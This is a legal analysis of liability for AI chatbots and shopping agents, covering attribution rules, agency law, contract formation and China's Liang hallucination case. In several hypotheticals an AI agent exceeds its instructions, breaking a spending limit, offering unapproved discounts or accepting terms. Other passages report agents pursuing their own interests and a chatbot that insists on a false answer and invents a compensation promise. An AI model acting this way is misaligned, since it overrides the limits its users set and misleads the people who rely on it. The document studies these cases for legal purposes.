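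The airline's best argument for attributing the message to someone else is that it had little control over what the chatbot said. The vendor may have written the instructions, the developer's training affects how readily the model makes promises, and nobody at the airline chose the words. But UNCITRAL wrote article 7 with businesses that have little control over the programming in mind, so that lack of control can hardly be enough to escape it. The airline also had the control that mattered most here, since it could have told the vendor to stop the chatbot from handling refunds or to have it pass them to an employee.

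UETA supports the same conclusion less directly. The drafters' phrase about the person "operating or programing" a machine could describe the vendor, and perhaps even the developer. They did not need to choose between parties in their own examples, such as the stock computer, because only one business is behind the machine. But the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws also writes that machines bind their user and that the employer of a tool is responsible for it. Both descriptions fit the airline better than they fit its suppliers.

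Even if the message is attributed to the airline, the vendor and the developer may still be responsible to it, since the Model Law leaves open any claim the airline has against the companies that designed or ran the system. The airline might pay the passenger and then recover the money from the vendor under their contract. It could not use that contract to make her seek payment from the vendor instead, because an agreed procedure for attribution applies only between the parties who agreed to it.

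### When the answer changes

The assistant's message can be the vendor's act when the vendor is doing business for itself. Suppose the vendor also sells travel insurance through the airline's chat window, and the chatbot offers the passenger one of the vendor's policies. The vendor is using the system to make that offer and would collect the premium. The same conversation could then contain a refund promise by the airline and an insurance offer by the vendor.

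If the passenger asks ChatGPT about refunds and gets the answer that the airline will pay $420, that answer is not the airline's act, because the airline has not used ChatGPT for anything. The obvious party to attribute it to is OpenAI, which runs the product, although the Model Law may not apply to an answer that doesn't clearly form or perform a contract.

OpenAI is also the obvious candidate for the message about the shop owner's overnight report. Even if the message was OpenAI's act, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had promised him a comparison of twelve suppliers and whether it had to keep that promise.

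The laptop purchase is most plausibly the user's act, because she started the shopping agent, set the $500 limit and received the laptop. The company that provides the agent has far more control over how it works, but it was not buying a computer. The service plan is harder to attribute. If the provider had designed the agent to accept such plans in return for a commission from sellers, it would have controlled that part of the deal and profited from it. A court might then hesitate to treat accepting the plan as the user's act, although the Model Law does not explicitly provide for dividing a purchase this way.

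Fraud can also change the answer. If a criminal copies the airline's website and adds his own chatbot, he is that chatbot's user, not the airline. A break-in is a harder case because the airline did deploy the chatbot that the intruder took over. UETA's drafters expected businesses to blame hackers for some messages, and thought security procedures, such as access codes, might be needed to show that a message came from the business. In these cases authentication has to come before attribution, because a court cannot sensibly decide whose act a message was until it knows which system produced it and who controlled that system.

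The passenger might instead have bought her ticket through a travel website whose own chatbot promised the refund. The message is the website's act because the website used the chatbot. But the website may have been selling tickets for the airline, and UNCITRAL accepts that a person who uses an automated system may be doing so on behalf of someone else. Attribution establishes only that the message is the website's act. Whether the promise also commits the airline depends on agency law, particularly on what authority the airline gave the website or appeared to give it.

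## What authority does an assistant have?

The travel website that promised the refund is a company, so whether it committed the airline is an ordinary question of agency law. An agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. The leading summary of the US rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, drew it up mainly from court decisions. Courts often follow it, although it isn't a statute. The question is harder for a chatbot because, under the Restatement, a program can't be an agent.

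### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Actual authority comes from what the principal told the agent. If the airline's contract lets the website approve refunds of up to $500, the website can promise the passenger $420 on the airline's behalf. Instructions rarely cover everything, so actual authority also extends to what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an employer who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by a $150 overnight service, although two others would have cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive service, because the document was urgent and the employer had given no instructions about method or price.

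Apparent authority comes from what the principal conveyed to the other side. The passenger must reasonably believe that the website can approve refunds, and her belief must be traceable to something the airline said or did. An email from the airline telling customers that "our partner" handles refunds would help her, as would an earlier refund that the website promised her and the airline paid. The website's own claim to have authority doesn't help by itself, because otherwise anyone could gain power over the airline by claiming to have it. A private instruction never to promise refunds doesn't protect the airline from a passenger who had no way of knowing about it.

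Ratification is a principal's approval of a promise after it was made. If the airline learns what the website promised and tells the passenger that it will pay, the promise takes effect as though the website had been authorised from the start. A principal can also ratify by conduct, such as knowingly keeping the benefit of a deal. It must know the important facts and accept either the whole transaction or none of it.

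If the passenger cannot prove any of these, she may still have a claim against the website. Someone who purports to act for a principal normally gives an implied warranty of authority, a guarantee that they have the power they are using. The website would have broken that guarantee and would have to compensate her.

### Programs as instruments

Suppose now that the promise came from the airline's own chatbot. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Restatement requires an agent to be a legal person and classes computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. The drafters wrote that this was the position "at present", which leaves some room for change. Powell argues that the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, and that the law should recognise systems with more autonomy as persons.

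Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, argue that the law can deal well with tools. They borrow an example from the Restatement in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer on credit from a local shop. The owner has to pay even if the dog goes without being told to. The dog's authority doesn't matter, because the owner is using the dog to buy the beer.

Courts have treated machines in much the same way. Seng and Tan cite a US decision from 1933 about a coin-operated gas meter and an English one from 1971 about a car park ticket machine. In both, the machine's owner made a contract with the customer even though no employee took part.

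They also think that treating software as an agent would create new problems. A program that exceeded its authority could not honour a warranty of authority. If the customer could enforce the warranty against the program's owner instead, the owner would be both principal and agent. If she could enforce it against the developer, software companies would become agents in transactions they knew nothing about.

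Their 2021 claim that programs could not handle an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including new ones, is now partly outdated, because general-purpose assistants can do much of this. But their main legal point is about personality, which even a more capable program lacks unless a legislature or court grants it.

A more lasting objection concerns who bears the loss when software goes wrong. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whose work Seng and Tan answer, would treat programs as legal agents. They distinguish three kinds of error:

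- In a specification error, the program correctly applies a rule that the user got wrong, such as a $1,000 limit that should have been $100.
- In an induction error, the program uses its discretion to make a contract that the user did not authorise and objects to.
- In a malfunction error, a fault in the software or hardware stops the user's rules from having their intended effect.

Chopra and White think the user should bear the first kind, and that for the other two, whoever suffers the loss should be able to recover it from the company that operates the program. They argue that the tool theory leaves the user responsible for all three.

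Seng and Tan reply that this assumes there is only one tool. They suggest that on eBay, the buyer, the seller and eBay each have a program acting for them. The buyer and seller should bear their own specification and induction errors, while eBay should bear malfunctions because it built and runs all three programs.

That works fairly well on a platform that has a contract with both sides. It is less convincing when someone sends a shopping agent to an independent shop. The shop has no contract with the agent's provider, so it will seek payment from the buyer even if the provider's software malfunctioned.

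A language model's mistakes are also difficult to sort into these categories. The law firm Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and receives 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. A person would have understood the instruction, so the user will call this a malfunction. But the software may have worked as designed, and the provider will say the instruction was unclear.

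### What agency law can add

Some scholars accept that software is not legally an agent but still find agency law useful. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses it to identify what can go wrong when people delegate tasks to AI. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms, and look mostly to software engineering for ways to avoid them.

One such problem is discretion. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which site to use, what to sell or how to market it. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably, based on what the principal wanted, and sometimes ask for clarification. The tool theory has no equivalent rule, because people don't expect a tool such as a gas meter to ask what its owner meant.

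Another is loyalty. A human agent may not secretly profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse the principal's confidential information. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But businesses build these agents, and a user may not know that a shopping agent favours sellers who pay its provider.

Agency law also protects third parties. Desai and Riedl point out that a seller needs to know who is buying to judge whether the buyer can pay. If a human agent hides that they are acting for a principal, the agent becomes a party to the contract and the seller can at least hold the agent to the deal, but a program cannot provide this protection.

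Most of the penalties that deter human agents from misconduct do not work on software either. An agent who exceeds their authority may lose their pay or have to cover the cost, but a program has no pay or money to lose. Kolt adds that agency law is mainly designed for people who are capable but disloyal, whereas AI agents often fail because they lack the ability to do the task.

In *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and colleagues raise the more basic problem that it is often unclear who the principal is. A traveller who asks an airline's booking assistant for a flight under $300 may feel that it works for her, but the airline is the principal and she is at most the third party. Even an assistant she has chosen herself follows rules set by the company that trained the model and the company that runs the product. Those rules can override her instructions, so the assistant cannot give her the undivided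 loyalty that agency law demands.

*Agents Aren't Agents* finds it most plausible to treat the company that provides the service as the agent, fully responsible for what its software does. This meets the Restatement's requirement that an agent be a person, and it gives the user someone to sue. But agency depends on consent, and a provider whose terms say it merely supplies software will deny that it agreed to act for anyone.

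### When an assistant exceeds its instructions

These theories agree about most transactions. If an assistant does what its user or deployer wanted, the resulting contract binds that person whether the assistant is a tool or something like an agent. They can give different results when it exceeds a limit, especially if the other side knew about the limit:

| Theory | The other side could not see the limit | The other side knew the limit | Who else might have to pay |
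|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is a tool | The contract binds the user or deployer, unless the law of mistake helps | The message is still that person's act, but the law of mistake may undo the deal | The provider, if its contract or the law of negligence makes it liable |
| Agency rules apply to the assistant by analogy | The contract binds that person if their own conduct made the authority look real | No contract, unless that person ratifies it | Nobody, because the assistant cannot honour a warranty of authority |
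| The provider is the agent | Same as above | Same as above | The provider, for exceeding its instructions or claiming authority it lacked |

The theories also differ when the principal has done nothing to suggest that the assistant has authority. Suppose a shop uses a program only to arrange deliveries, and its suppliers know this. The program then emails a supplier and agrees to pay 10% more for stock. Under the tool theory, the email is the shop's act, so the shop needs another argument to get out of the deal. Under agency rules, the supplier has a weak case, because a delivery scheduler would not normally have power over prices.

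The agent and tool views differ perhaps most sharply over an assistant's statements about itself. A chatbot may well tell a customer, "I'm authorised to approve this." If the chatbot is like an agent, the customer cannot rely on that statement alone. If it is a tool, the statement is the company's own, so a customer who believes it is relying on something the company, as principal, said, which is what apparent authority requires.

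The tool theory seems to go too far if it binds the company to whatever its chatbot says. A customer who has read that the chatbot cannot change prices should not be able to rely on its claim that it can. A sensible compromise is to attribute the chatbot's words to the company, as the US and UNCITRAL rules on automated contracts do, and then ask what the customer could reasonably believe given everything the company had conveyed.

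### A discount that nobody approved

A furniture shop puts a support bot on its website and instructs it to answer questions and encourage sales. A customer is hesitating over a $900 sofa. The bot tells her it can take 20% off if she orders today, which brings the price to $720. No one at the shop has approved any discounts.

The bot's instructions are the first place to look for actual authority. "Encourage sales" is a broad phrase, but a newly hired human assistant would probably not read it as permission to give away $180. The case changes if the shop has also connected the bot to a tool that creates discount codes of up to 25%. A person given both the instruction and the tool could reasonably conclude that they were supposed to use the tool.

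The question is what a reasonable person in the bot's position would have understood, because it is unclear what an AI agent believes. Kolt notes that researchers have not agreed on how to find out what such systems "know". Logs of the bot's instructions and tools would be more useful evidence than its explanation of why it offered the discount.

Past conduct can also create actual authority. If the shop had seen a human assistant give 10% off for months and never objected, the assistant could reasonably take this as approval. A stateless bot doesn't learn from the shop's silence. A court might still give weight to the fact that the shop knew about the discounts and left the bot running.

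For apparent authority, the bot's private instructions matter much less than what the shop showed the customer:

- **The website.** A banner inviting visitors to "ask our assistant about today's deals" would suggest that the bot can offer discounts. A clear notice beside the chat window that it cannot change prices would suggest the opposite.
- **The bot's title.** People expect a "sales adviser" to have some say over prices. They would not expect this of an "order tracker".
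- **Its past conduct.** If the shop honoured a 15% discount from the bot last month, the same customer has good reason to believe in the next one. Discounts it gave to strangers don't help her unless she had heard about them.
- **The size and kind of concession.** Shops often take 20% off a sofa. Few give one away, and a customer who is offered one for a dollar has much less reason to believe that the shop meant it.

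On these facts the customer has a reasonable case if the shop called the bot a sales adviser and said nothing about its limits. Her case would be weaker if she got the discount by falsely telling the bot that the manager had already agreed to it, because her belief would then not be based on anything the shop had conveyed.

The passenger's refund is a somewhat easier case than the sofa. An airline that directs passengers to a support chatbot for help with their tickets suggests that the chatbot has authority to handle refunds, which are a normal part of support. The airline's published policy counts against that authority, but mainly if the passenger had seen it or had good reason to check.

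The shop could also ratify the discount. If an employee sees the $720 order, notices the discount and sends the sofa anyway, the shop can't later bill the customer for the other $180. But ratification may not apply to a tool, because it requires someone to have acted as an agent. A court could still reach the same result by holding that the shop accepted a $720 order when it shipped the sofa.

Some businesses pay for such mistakes. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who ran a company largely with AI tools. When his customer-service software misquoted prices, he honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. A business may prefer losing some money to arguing with its customers, so his decision doesn't show that the law required him to honour the quotes.

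### A $140 purchase

The user's case looks different because the assistant deals with a stranger on behalf of the person who instructed it. For example, a man might tell his shopping agent to buy a coffee grinder for up to $100. The agent buys one for $140 and accepts terms that include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

Under the tool theory, the purchase is his. Proskauer reads UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions, as placing responsibility on users by default because they most immediately set their tools to work. The $100 limit was his instruction to his own software, and the seller had nothing to do with it.

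He would do better under agency law on actual authority, because the agent plainly had no permission to spend $140. Apparent authority is harder to assess. Many shopping agents fill in the checkout page just as their users would, so the seller may not know there is an agent, let alone have a belief about its authority.

The Restatement addresses this problem for human agents who do not reveal that they have a principal. The principal cannot rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than the seller would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal. People who let an agent use their payment card commonly let it spend $140, so the hidden limit probably would not protect the buyer.

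The buyer has a much better argument if the seller could see the limit. The Future of Privacy Forum describes technical protocols that let a shopping agent send a merchant the limits of its authority. A seller whose system received the $100 limit and still charged $140 could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to pay that much. Under the tool theory, the buyer would have to rely on the law of mistake and argue that the seller knew the order was wrong.

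UETA also lets people cancel some erroneous transactions if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The rule covers an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it fits a buyer who types 10 instead of 1 at a shop's automated checkout better than one whose own agent ignores a spending limit. The buyer must also report the error promptly and must not have used the goods. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless treats the rule as a significant limit on purchases by shopping agents, and notes that companies cannot remove it by contract.

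Whether he is bound may depend on what he does when the grinder arrives. If he sees the $140 charge, keeps the grinder and uses it for a month, he has probably ratified the purchase. To avoid that, he should object and offer to return it as soon as he discovers the price.

### The terms that came with it

Even if the purchase binds him, he may not have agreed to every term. The law firm FBT Gibbons asks which terms applied, what act counted as accepting them, when it happened, and how much discretion the user had given the agent. Its analysis relies on general contract principles and cites no ruling on terms accepted by an AI agent.

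Several sets of terms may apply to one purchase, including those of the shop, the marketplace, the payment company and the agent's provider. The buyer's acceptance could be his original instruction, a general permission in his settings or the agent's click at the checkout. If he gave the instruction on Monday and the agent found a grinder on Friday, the shop might have changed its terms in between.

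The click is the most likely act of acceptance, since it came after the shop had presented its terms. Whether it counts as the buyer's acceptance depends on the agent's authority. Actual authority includes the steps necessary to carry out an instruction. If nobody can buy a grinder from this shop without accepting the arbitration clause, permission to buy one there probably includes permission to accept the clause. But the agent had no permission to spend $140, so the buyer could argue that it had no authority to make this purchase on any terms.

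The laptop buyer from the first section has a better argument against her $15-a-month service plan. Three monthly payments would bring her spending from $460 to $505, over her $500 limit. If she could have bought the laptop without the plan, the assistant did not need to accept it to carry out her instruction, and accepting it arguably broke her spending limit too. Her argument is weaker under the tool theory, because accepting the plan was her act just as much as buying the laptop was.

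FBT Gibbons thinks buyers may also have more success with unconscionability, a doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce seriously unfair terms. Courts usually look at both how the parties made the agreement and what it contains. Online sellers normally defend how the agreement was made by saying that the customer had a chance to read the terms. That defense is weaker when a program went through the checkout and the customer never saw the page.

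This argument may not help the man with the grinder very much. He used an agent partly to avoid going through a checkout himself, and a customer who ticks the box without reading is generally bound too. As FBT Gibbons accepts, terms do not become harsher because a program agreed to them. The argument is more promising when a term is unfair in itself, particularly if the agent's provider gave users no way to see the terms before the agent accepted them.

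The design of the checkout affects what evidence is available. If the agent goes to the shop's website, the shop can show which terms appeared there. If the purchase happens inside the agent's chat window, the shop may know little about what anyone saw. An order sent directly from one computer system to another may leave clear proof of the purchase but much less proof that anyone agreed to the terms.

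Ratification could also settle which terms bind the buyer. Because a principal must ratify all of a transaction or none of it, the buyer can't keep the grinder and reject only the arbitration clause. He might argue that he didn't ratify the clause because he didn't know about it. A court could reply that he knew the purchase came with terms and chose to keep the grinder without reading them.

### Recourse against the agent's provider

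A human agent who spent $140 after being told to stop at $100 would generally have to compensate the principal for the loss. If the provider counts as the buyer's agent, as *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests, the buyer has a similar claim against the provider. His loss may be $40, or less if the grinder is better than the one he would otherwise have bought.

The provider's terms of service will probably be its main defence. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices of this kind generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, for example because the company hid them or they are unconscionable, but few people would go to court over $40.

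Contracts can also weaken the duties that agency law imposes. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that US courts generally let a principal agree to less protection, and that users of large platforms routinely accept such terms without real power to negotiate. In some professions, such as law and the sale of property, legislation imposes duties that clients cannot waive, but most of the work people give to AI agents has no comparable rules.

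The buyer's claim would be stronger if the provider had steered him towards the $140 grinder for its own benefit. UETA's drafters traced the intention behind an automated contract to both programming and using the machine. Proskauer points out that this seems to assume the programmer and the user want much the same thing. But a provider might design its agent to favour a commercial partner, even when another shop offers better value.

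Proskauer doubts that a mild preference of this kind would shift responsibility from the user to the provider. But for a human agent, a secret commission would be a clear breach of the duty of loyalty, and the agent might have to hand it over. Agency law therefore offers the buyer protection that the tool theory does not, if he can persuade a court that the company had agreed to act for him.

### Agreeing in advance who bears the risk

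Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle much of this by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, prepared for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The version dated 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute had not approved or adopted.

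As a basic rule, a business bears the legal effects of what its automated system does for the purposes of the contract. The draft lets the parties make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which they can define in one of three ways. Suppose a café chain sets its purchasing system to pay no more than $100 for a grinder, and the system agrees to pay a regular supplier $140.

Under the first definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the limits or purposes stated in the contract. The café chain could use the exception only if the contract contained the $100 limit. Under the second, an action is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it. If grinders often cost $140, the supplier would have a good argument that the action was foreseeable. Both definitions protect a supplier who could not have known about the limit, much as apparent authority does.

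The third covers any departure from the limits the user set under the contract. It could release the café chain even if the supplier never saw the $100 setting, so it works more like a rule under which only actual authority counts. A supplier should be wary of agreeing to it without a way to check the buyer's settings.

The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. The draft has four options:

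- The business whose system acted is not bound.
- It can promptly object, and the two sides review the action and may agree to release it.
- It is not bound and must promptly say so, but it can also choose to accept the deal.
- It is not bound if it gives prompt notice, and otherwise the deal stands.

The third option resembles ratification, since the café chain could decide it wants the grinders after all. The fourth gives the supplier more certainty, because silence leaves the contract in place. The second gives the café chain the least protection, because the supplier can refuse to release it.

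Other terms require each business to make sure that its system's settings match the contract, and allow the parties to list which systems they may use. Under one option, a business that uses an unlisted system is responsible for everything that system does and for the other side's losses.

Terms like these bind only the businesses that agree to them. They would not help the man with the coffee grinder, because the draft does not cover consumer contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner expect that any consumer version would need changes, partly because of the law on unfair terms.

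## When the words amount to a binding offer or promise

Most people who chat with an assistant have no contract that specifies in advance which of its statements are binding. Even if a court attributes the refund message to the airline and accepts that the chatbot had authority over refunds, it must still decide whether the message created an obligation, because many business statements don't. For example, "We're the friendliest airline in the sky" is the airline's own statement, but it doesn't entitle a passenger to sue over a rude crew.

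### Offers and invitations to deal

An offer is a proposal on stated terms that the other side only has to accept. An invitation to deal is a request for other people to make offers. In common-law countries, a price tag in a shop is normally an invitation, so the customer makes the offer at the till and the shop can refuse it.

Online shops often write the same arrangement into their terms. In the Hsinchu District Court's *民事小額判決 114年度竹小字第97號* (2025), a small-claims judgment from Taiwan, a man had ordered five robot vacuum cleaners at NT$680 each, and the order was later cancelled. The shopping site argued that its listing was only an invitation and that, under its terms, an order was an offer until the site confirmed it. The court dismissed the man's claim, but the site had also argued that another company was the seller, which alone would have defeated the claim.

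A chatbot's reply can look more like an offer than a listing does, because it goes to one person about one transaction. "Our sofas start at $700" still resembles a price tag, but "I can take 20% off this sofa if you order today" specifies the item, the price and how to accept. The furniture shop could argue that, under its checkout terms, the customer's $720 order was the offer and the shop was free to refuse it. That argument is weaker if the chatbot also told her the shop would honour the price.

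In common-law systems, a business can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer. A customer who had written "yes, I'll take it" before the withdrawal could argue that a contract already existed and that the business had to perform it.

Assistants can accept offers too. People's Daily's *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026) describes a man who was selling a sound card for 1,000 yuan and let a resale platform's AI manage the sale. The AI agreed to 400 yuan, and a buyer placed an order before the man noticed. He closed the order. If he had given the AI power to settle the price, the buyer could argue that they already had a contract.

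### Terms definite enough to enforce

A court can't enforce a promise unless it can tell what the promise requires. "$420 to your card within ten days" is clear enough, but "We'll make this right" is too vague. Courts can fill small gaps, for example by requiring delivery within a reasonable time, but they won't invent the main terms.

Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing court, makes a similar distinction in Beijing Daily's *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026). A statement by a shop's own chatbot that customers can have a full refund for goods damaged in transit can become a term of the sale, while "We'll do our best to coordinate" guarantees nothing. Li would also consider the product page, the order terms, later messages and the parties' usual dealings. The article is a fairly practical explanation for shoppers, not a ruling.

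An exact figure from a human employee suggests that someone looked into the matter. It is much weaker evidence that anyone made a decision when it comes from a language model, which can produce "$420 within ten days" as easily as "we'll make this right". But the passenger can't see that, and the legal test for certainty is only whether the words are clear.

### Something in return

Common-law courts also require consideration, and whether it exists often depends on when the promise was made. Suppose the passenger had asked, before buying her ticket, whether the airline refunds people who end up in hospital. If the chatbot said yes and she then paid her fare, the fare could be consideration for that promise. If the chatbot made the promise only after she had missed the flight, the fare would be past consideration, which generally doesn't count.

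*AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (Qi, 2026) reports a complaint of the earlier kind. A Chinese used-car platform's chatbot told a buyer that the price of 28,700 yuan included ownership transfer and registration fees. After he paid a 2,000-yuan deposit, a salesperson asked him for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. Chinese law doesn't require consideration, but he could probably show it in an English court, because he paid the deposit after the chatbot told him what the price covered.

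The airline's $500 voucher is easier to enforce than its $420 refund. The chatbot offered the voucher in exchange for closing her claim, and giving up a claim she honestly believes in is consideration. Promises that change a sale of goods are easier still to enforce in the United States. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for such sales, a buyer and seller can change an existing contract without new consideration. So if a furniture shop's chatbot agrees after the sale to take $50 off a scratched sofa, the shop might have to pay.

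Paying for a monthly subscription doesn't obviously make an assistant's promises binding. In June 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance launched a professional version of its general-purpose assistant, Doubao, that costs between 68 and 500 yuan a month. The lawyer He Yuan argues in Gu (2026), *豆包专业版最高500元包月 对于出现AI幻觉，豆包回复不负责*, that subscribers are paying for more and faster answers, not for a guarantee that the answers are right. A common-law court would probably take the same view of a promise of cash that the assistant made during a chat.

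### What the speaker meant and what the hearer understood

Common-law courts decide whether a speaker intended to be legally bound by looking at what a reasonable person in the hearer's position would have understood, whatever the speaker privately had in mind. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), an English company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. Mrs Carlill used one, caught influenza and asked for the money. The company argued that the advertisement was just sales talk, but it had also told readers that it had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show it was serious. The Court of Appeal held the company to its promise.

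Civil-law systems start from the declaration of intent, which has an inner side (the will) and an outer side (its expression). German law students learn the difference from the example of a man who waves to a friend at a wine auction. The auctioneer takes the wave as a bid, though the man didn't know he was declaring anything. Since a 1984 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, German courts have held people in his position to the outward meaning if they could have realised, with reasonable care, how others would take it. He can still undo the purchase for mistake, but must then compensate the seller for relying on his bid.

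The two systems therefore often reach similar results, although the German bidder can get out of the contract more easily. Neither system requires the chatbot to have a mind. The passenger would argue in England that the refund message looked like the airline's promise, and in Germany that the airline should have realised passengers would take such messages as promises. China's Civil Code likewise requires an offer to be definite and to show that its maker will be bound if the other side accepts.

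### Liang and the 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese trial court for disputes about online activity, applied these ideas to an assistant that promised compensation for its own mistake. Song and Wu (2026) give a full account of the case in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*.

A man surnamed Liang registered for a general-purpose chatbot app in March 2025 and accepted its user agreement. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university. Li Jiaohao (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* that he was asking on behalf of a sibling. The app gave him wrong information about a campus. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes the campus as invented, while Li Jiaohao reports that the app put the main campus in the wrong place.

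When Liang objected, the app insisted that it was right. It proposed to settle the argument by paying him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and it suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the error only after he gave it the university's own admissions information.

Liang did sue there, for 9,999 yuan. The company that developed and ran the app argued that the generated promise was not its declaration of intent, that it had taken reasonable care, and that Liang had not shown any loss, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

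Ivy Liang, a lawyer writing for the firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026. That seems slightly late, since Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) report in *Product Liability and Safety* that the court published the case on 29 December 2025. The full judgment was not yet public in February 2026, so most of what lawyers know about its reasoning comes from summaries.

### Why the promise did not bind the company

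The court began with legal capacity. An AI system is not a person in Chinese law, so the app could not make a declaration of intent of its own. The judges then considered whether the promise might be the company's declaration, and gave four reasons why it wasn't:

- Because the app is not a legal person, it could not act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intention.
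- Common attitudes and business practice gave Liang too little reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had outwardly agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

The second reason could mean two things. In the CTILS account, there was no evidence that the company had used the app to "preset, transmit, or externalize" an intention to pay compensation. This may require someone at the company to have chosen the particular promise beforehand. The airline's refund message would not meet that requirement either, since nobody at the airline wrote it. Or it may be enough for a business to give its chatbot a job that includes making such promises, in which case the airline's message would probably qualify.

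The third reason is close to the common law's outward test. It is also the most likely to become outdated, because few people in 2025 had any experience of AI companies paying out on their assistants' promises, and attitudes would change if some companies started to.

The ruling is also narrower than Ivy Liang's statement that AI providers are not bound by "hallucinated promises". According to Li Qiuling's summary in *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决：承诺无效* (2026), the court held that the promise was not the provider's declaration in the circumstances of this case. The answer could therefore be different when a company has done more to make the promise look like its own.

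German courts have been more willing to treat generated text as a company's own. A Munich court held in June 2026 that Google can be directly liable for its AI search summaries, as Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The Hamm court took a similar view of the medical practice's chatbot, according to DLA Piper. But those cases were about false statements. To win on the promise, Liang had to show both that the words were the company's and that the company had taken on a duty to pay, or had at least appeared to.

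### Fault, warnings and the missing loss

Liang also brought a tort claim over the wrong information. Product liability would have made his case easier, because a producer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. But the court held that the app was a service, so he had to prove fault.

It gave four reasons for this. A general-purpose assistant has no specific use against which anyone could test its quality. Its output is not usually highly dangerous. The provider can't adequately foresee or control that output. Strict liability might also hold back the industry, which is an argument about policy more than about the meaning of "product".

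The judges then set out what a careful provider must do:

- It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a direct warning at the right moment when a question involves serious interests.
- It must use the industry's usual methods for making answers more reliable.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comments appear alongside Song and Wu's report, explains that preventing prohibited content is a duty to achieve a result, so a provider whose app generates such content is at fault. To ensure accuracy, a provider only has to take reasonable measures. CTILS adds that the court would expect more from services in sensitive fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

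The company had put notices on the app's welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The court found that these measures amounted to reasonable care.

It is less clear how much a user can learn about promises from such notices. A user who has read that answers may be wrong might think it sensible for the company to offer money when they are. Users are also still disputing whether general warnings are enough. Caitongshe's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026) reports that a man sued Doubao's operator because the assistant had recommended an inauspicious date for his mother's burial. A Zhejiang court has heard the case, in which he argued that the app's general warnings were inadequate.

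Liang's tort claim also lacked evidence of any loss, although he said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing the dispute. The judges found that the error had not materially affected his decisions about applying.

That finding can't explain why Liang lost on the promise. If the promise had bound the company, he would have been entitled to payment even if he had spotted the error within a minute.

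### Automated sales and the missing link

An AI's lack of legal capacity isn't enough to explain why its promise doesn't bind the company using it. A car park machine can't form an intention either, yet its offers bind its owner. Under China's E-Commerce Law, contracts that businesses make through automated systems bind the party using the system. The court needed its other reasons to explain why Liang's case was different.

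Beijing Review (2026) describes the ruling as treating AI as a tool provided by its creator. That description doesn't explain the result, because the law usually holds people to what their tools do. The result depends on who was using the tool and for what purpose. The company in Liang's case ran an app that answered questions and wrote text for users, and there is no sign that it used the app to settle complaints or pay compensation.

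This lack of a connection between the promise and the provider's business seems to be the best support for the ruling. It is consistent with the court's second and fourth reasons, and it does not affect ordinary automated sales. It also resembles the UNCITRAL rule that attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It gives a sensible result in a stranger example from Sixth Tone's report, too. An AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a signing date, but nothing suggests that the company used its assistant to buy poetry.

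One objection is that a business could describe its chatbot's purpose as narrowly as it liked, perhaps in terms that nobody reads. The answer is to judge the purpose from what customers can see. A harder objection is that a general-purpose assistant has no particular purpose, so almost anything it writes is arguably part of its function. That is plausible for a poem or a draft contract, which the assistant writes for the user to use, but less so for a promise that the provider will hand over money. The distinction could be hard to draw, though, if an assistant tells a subscriber that the company will refund last month's fee, since the company does take payments and presumably refunds some of them.

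### A company's chatbot and a general-purpose assistant

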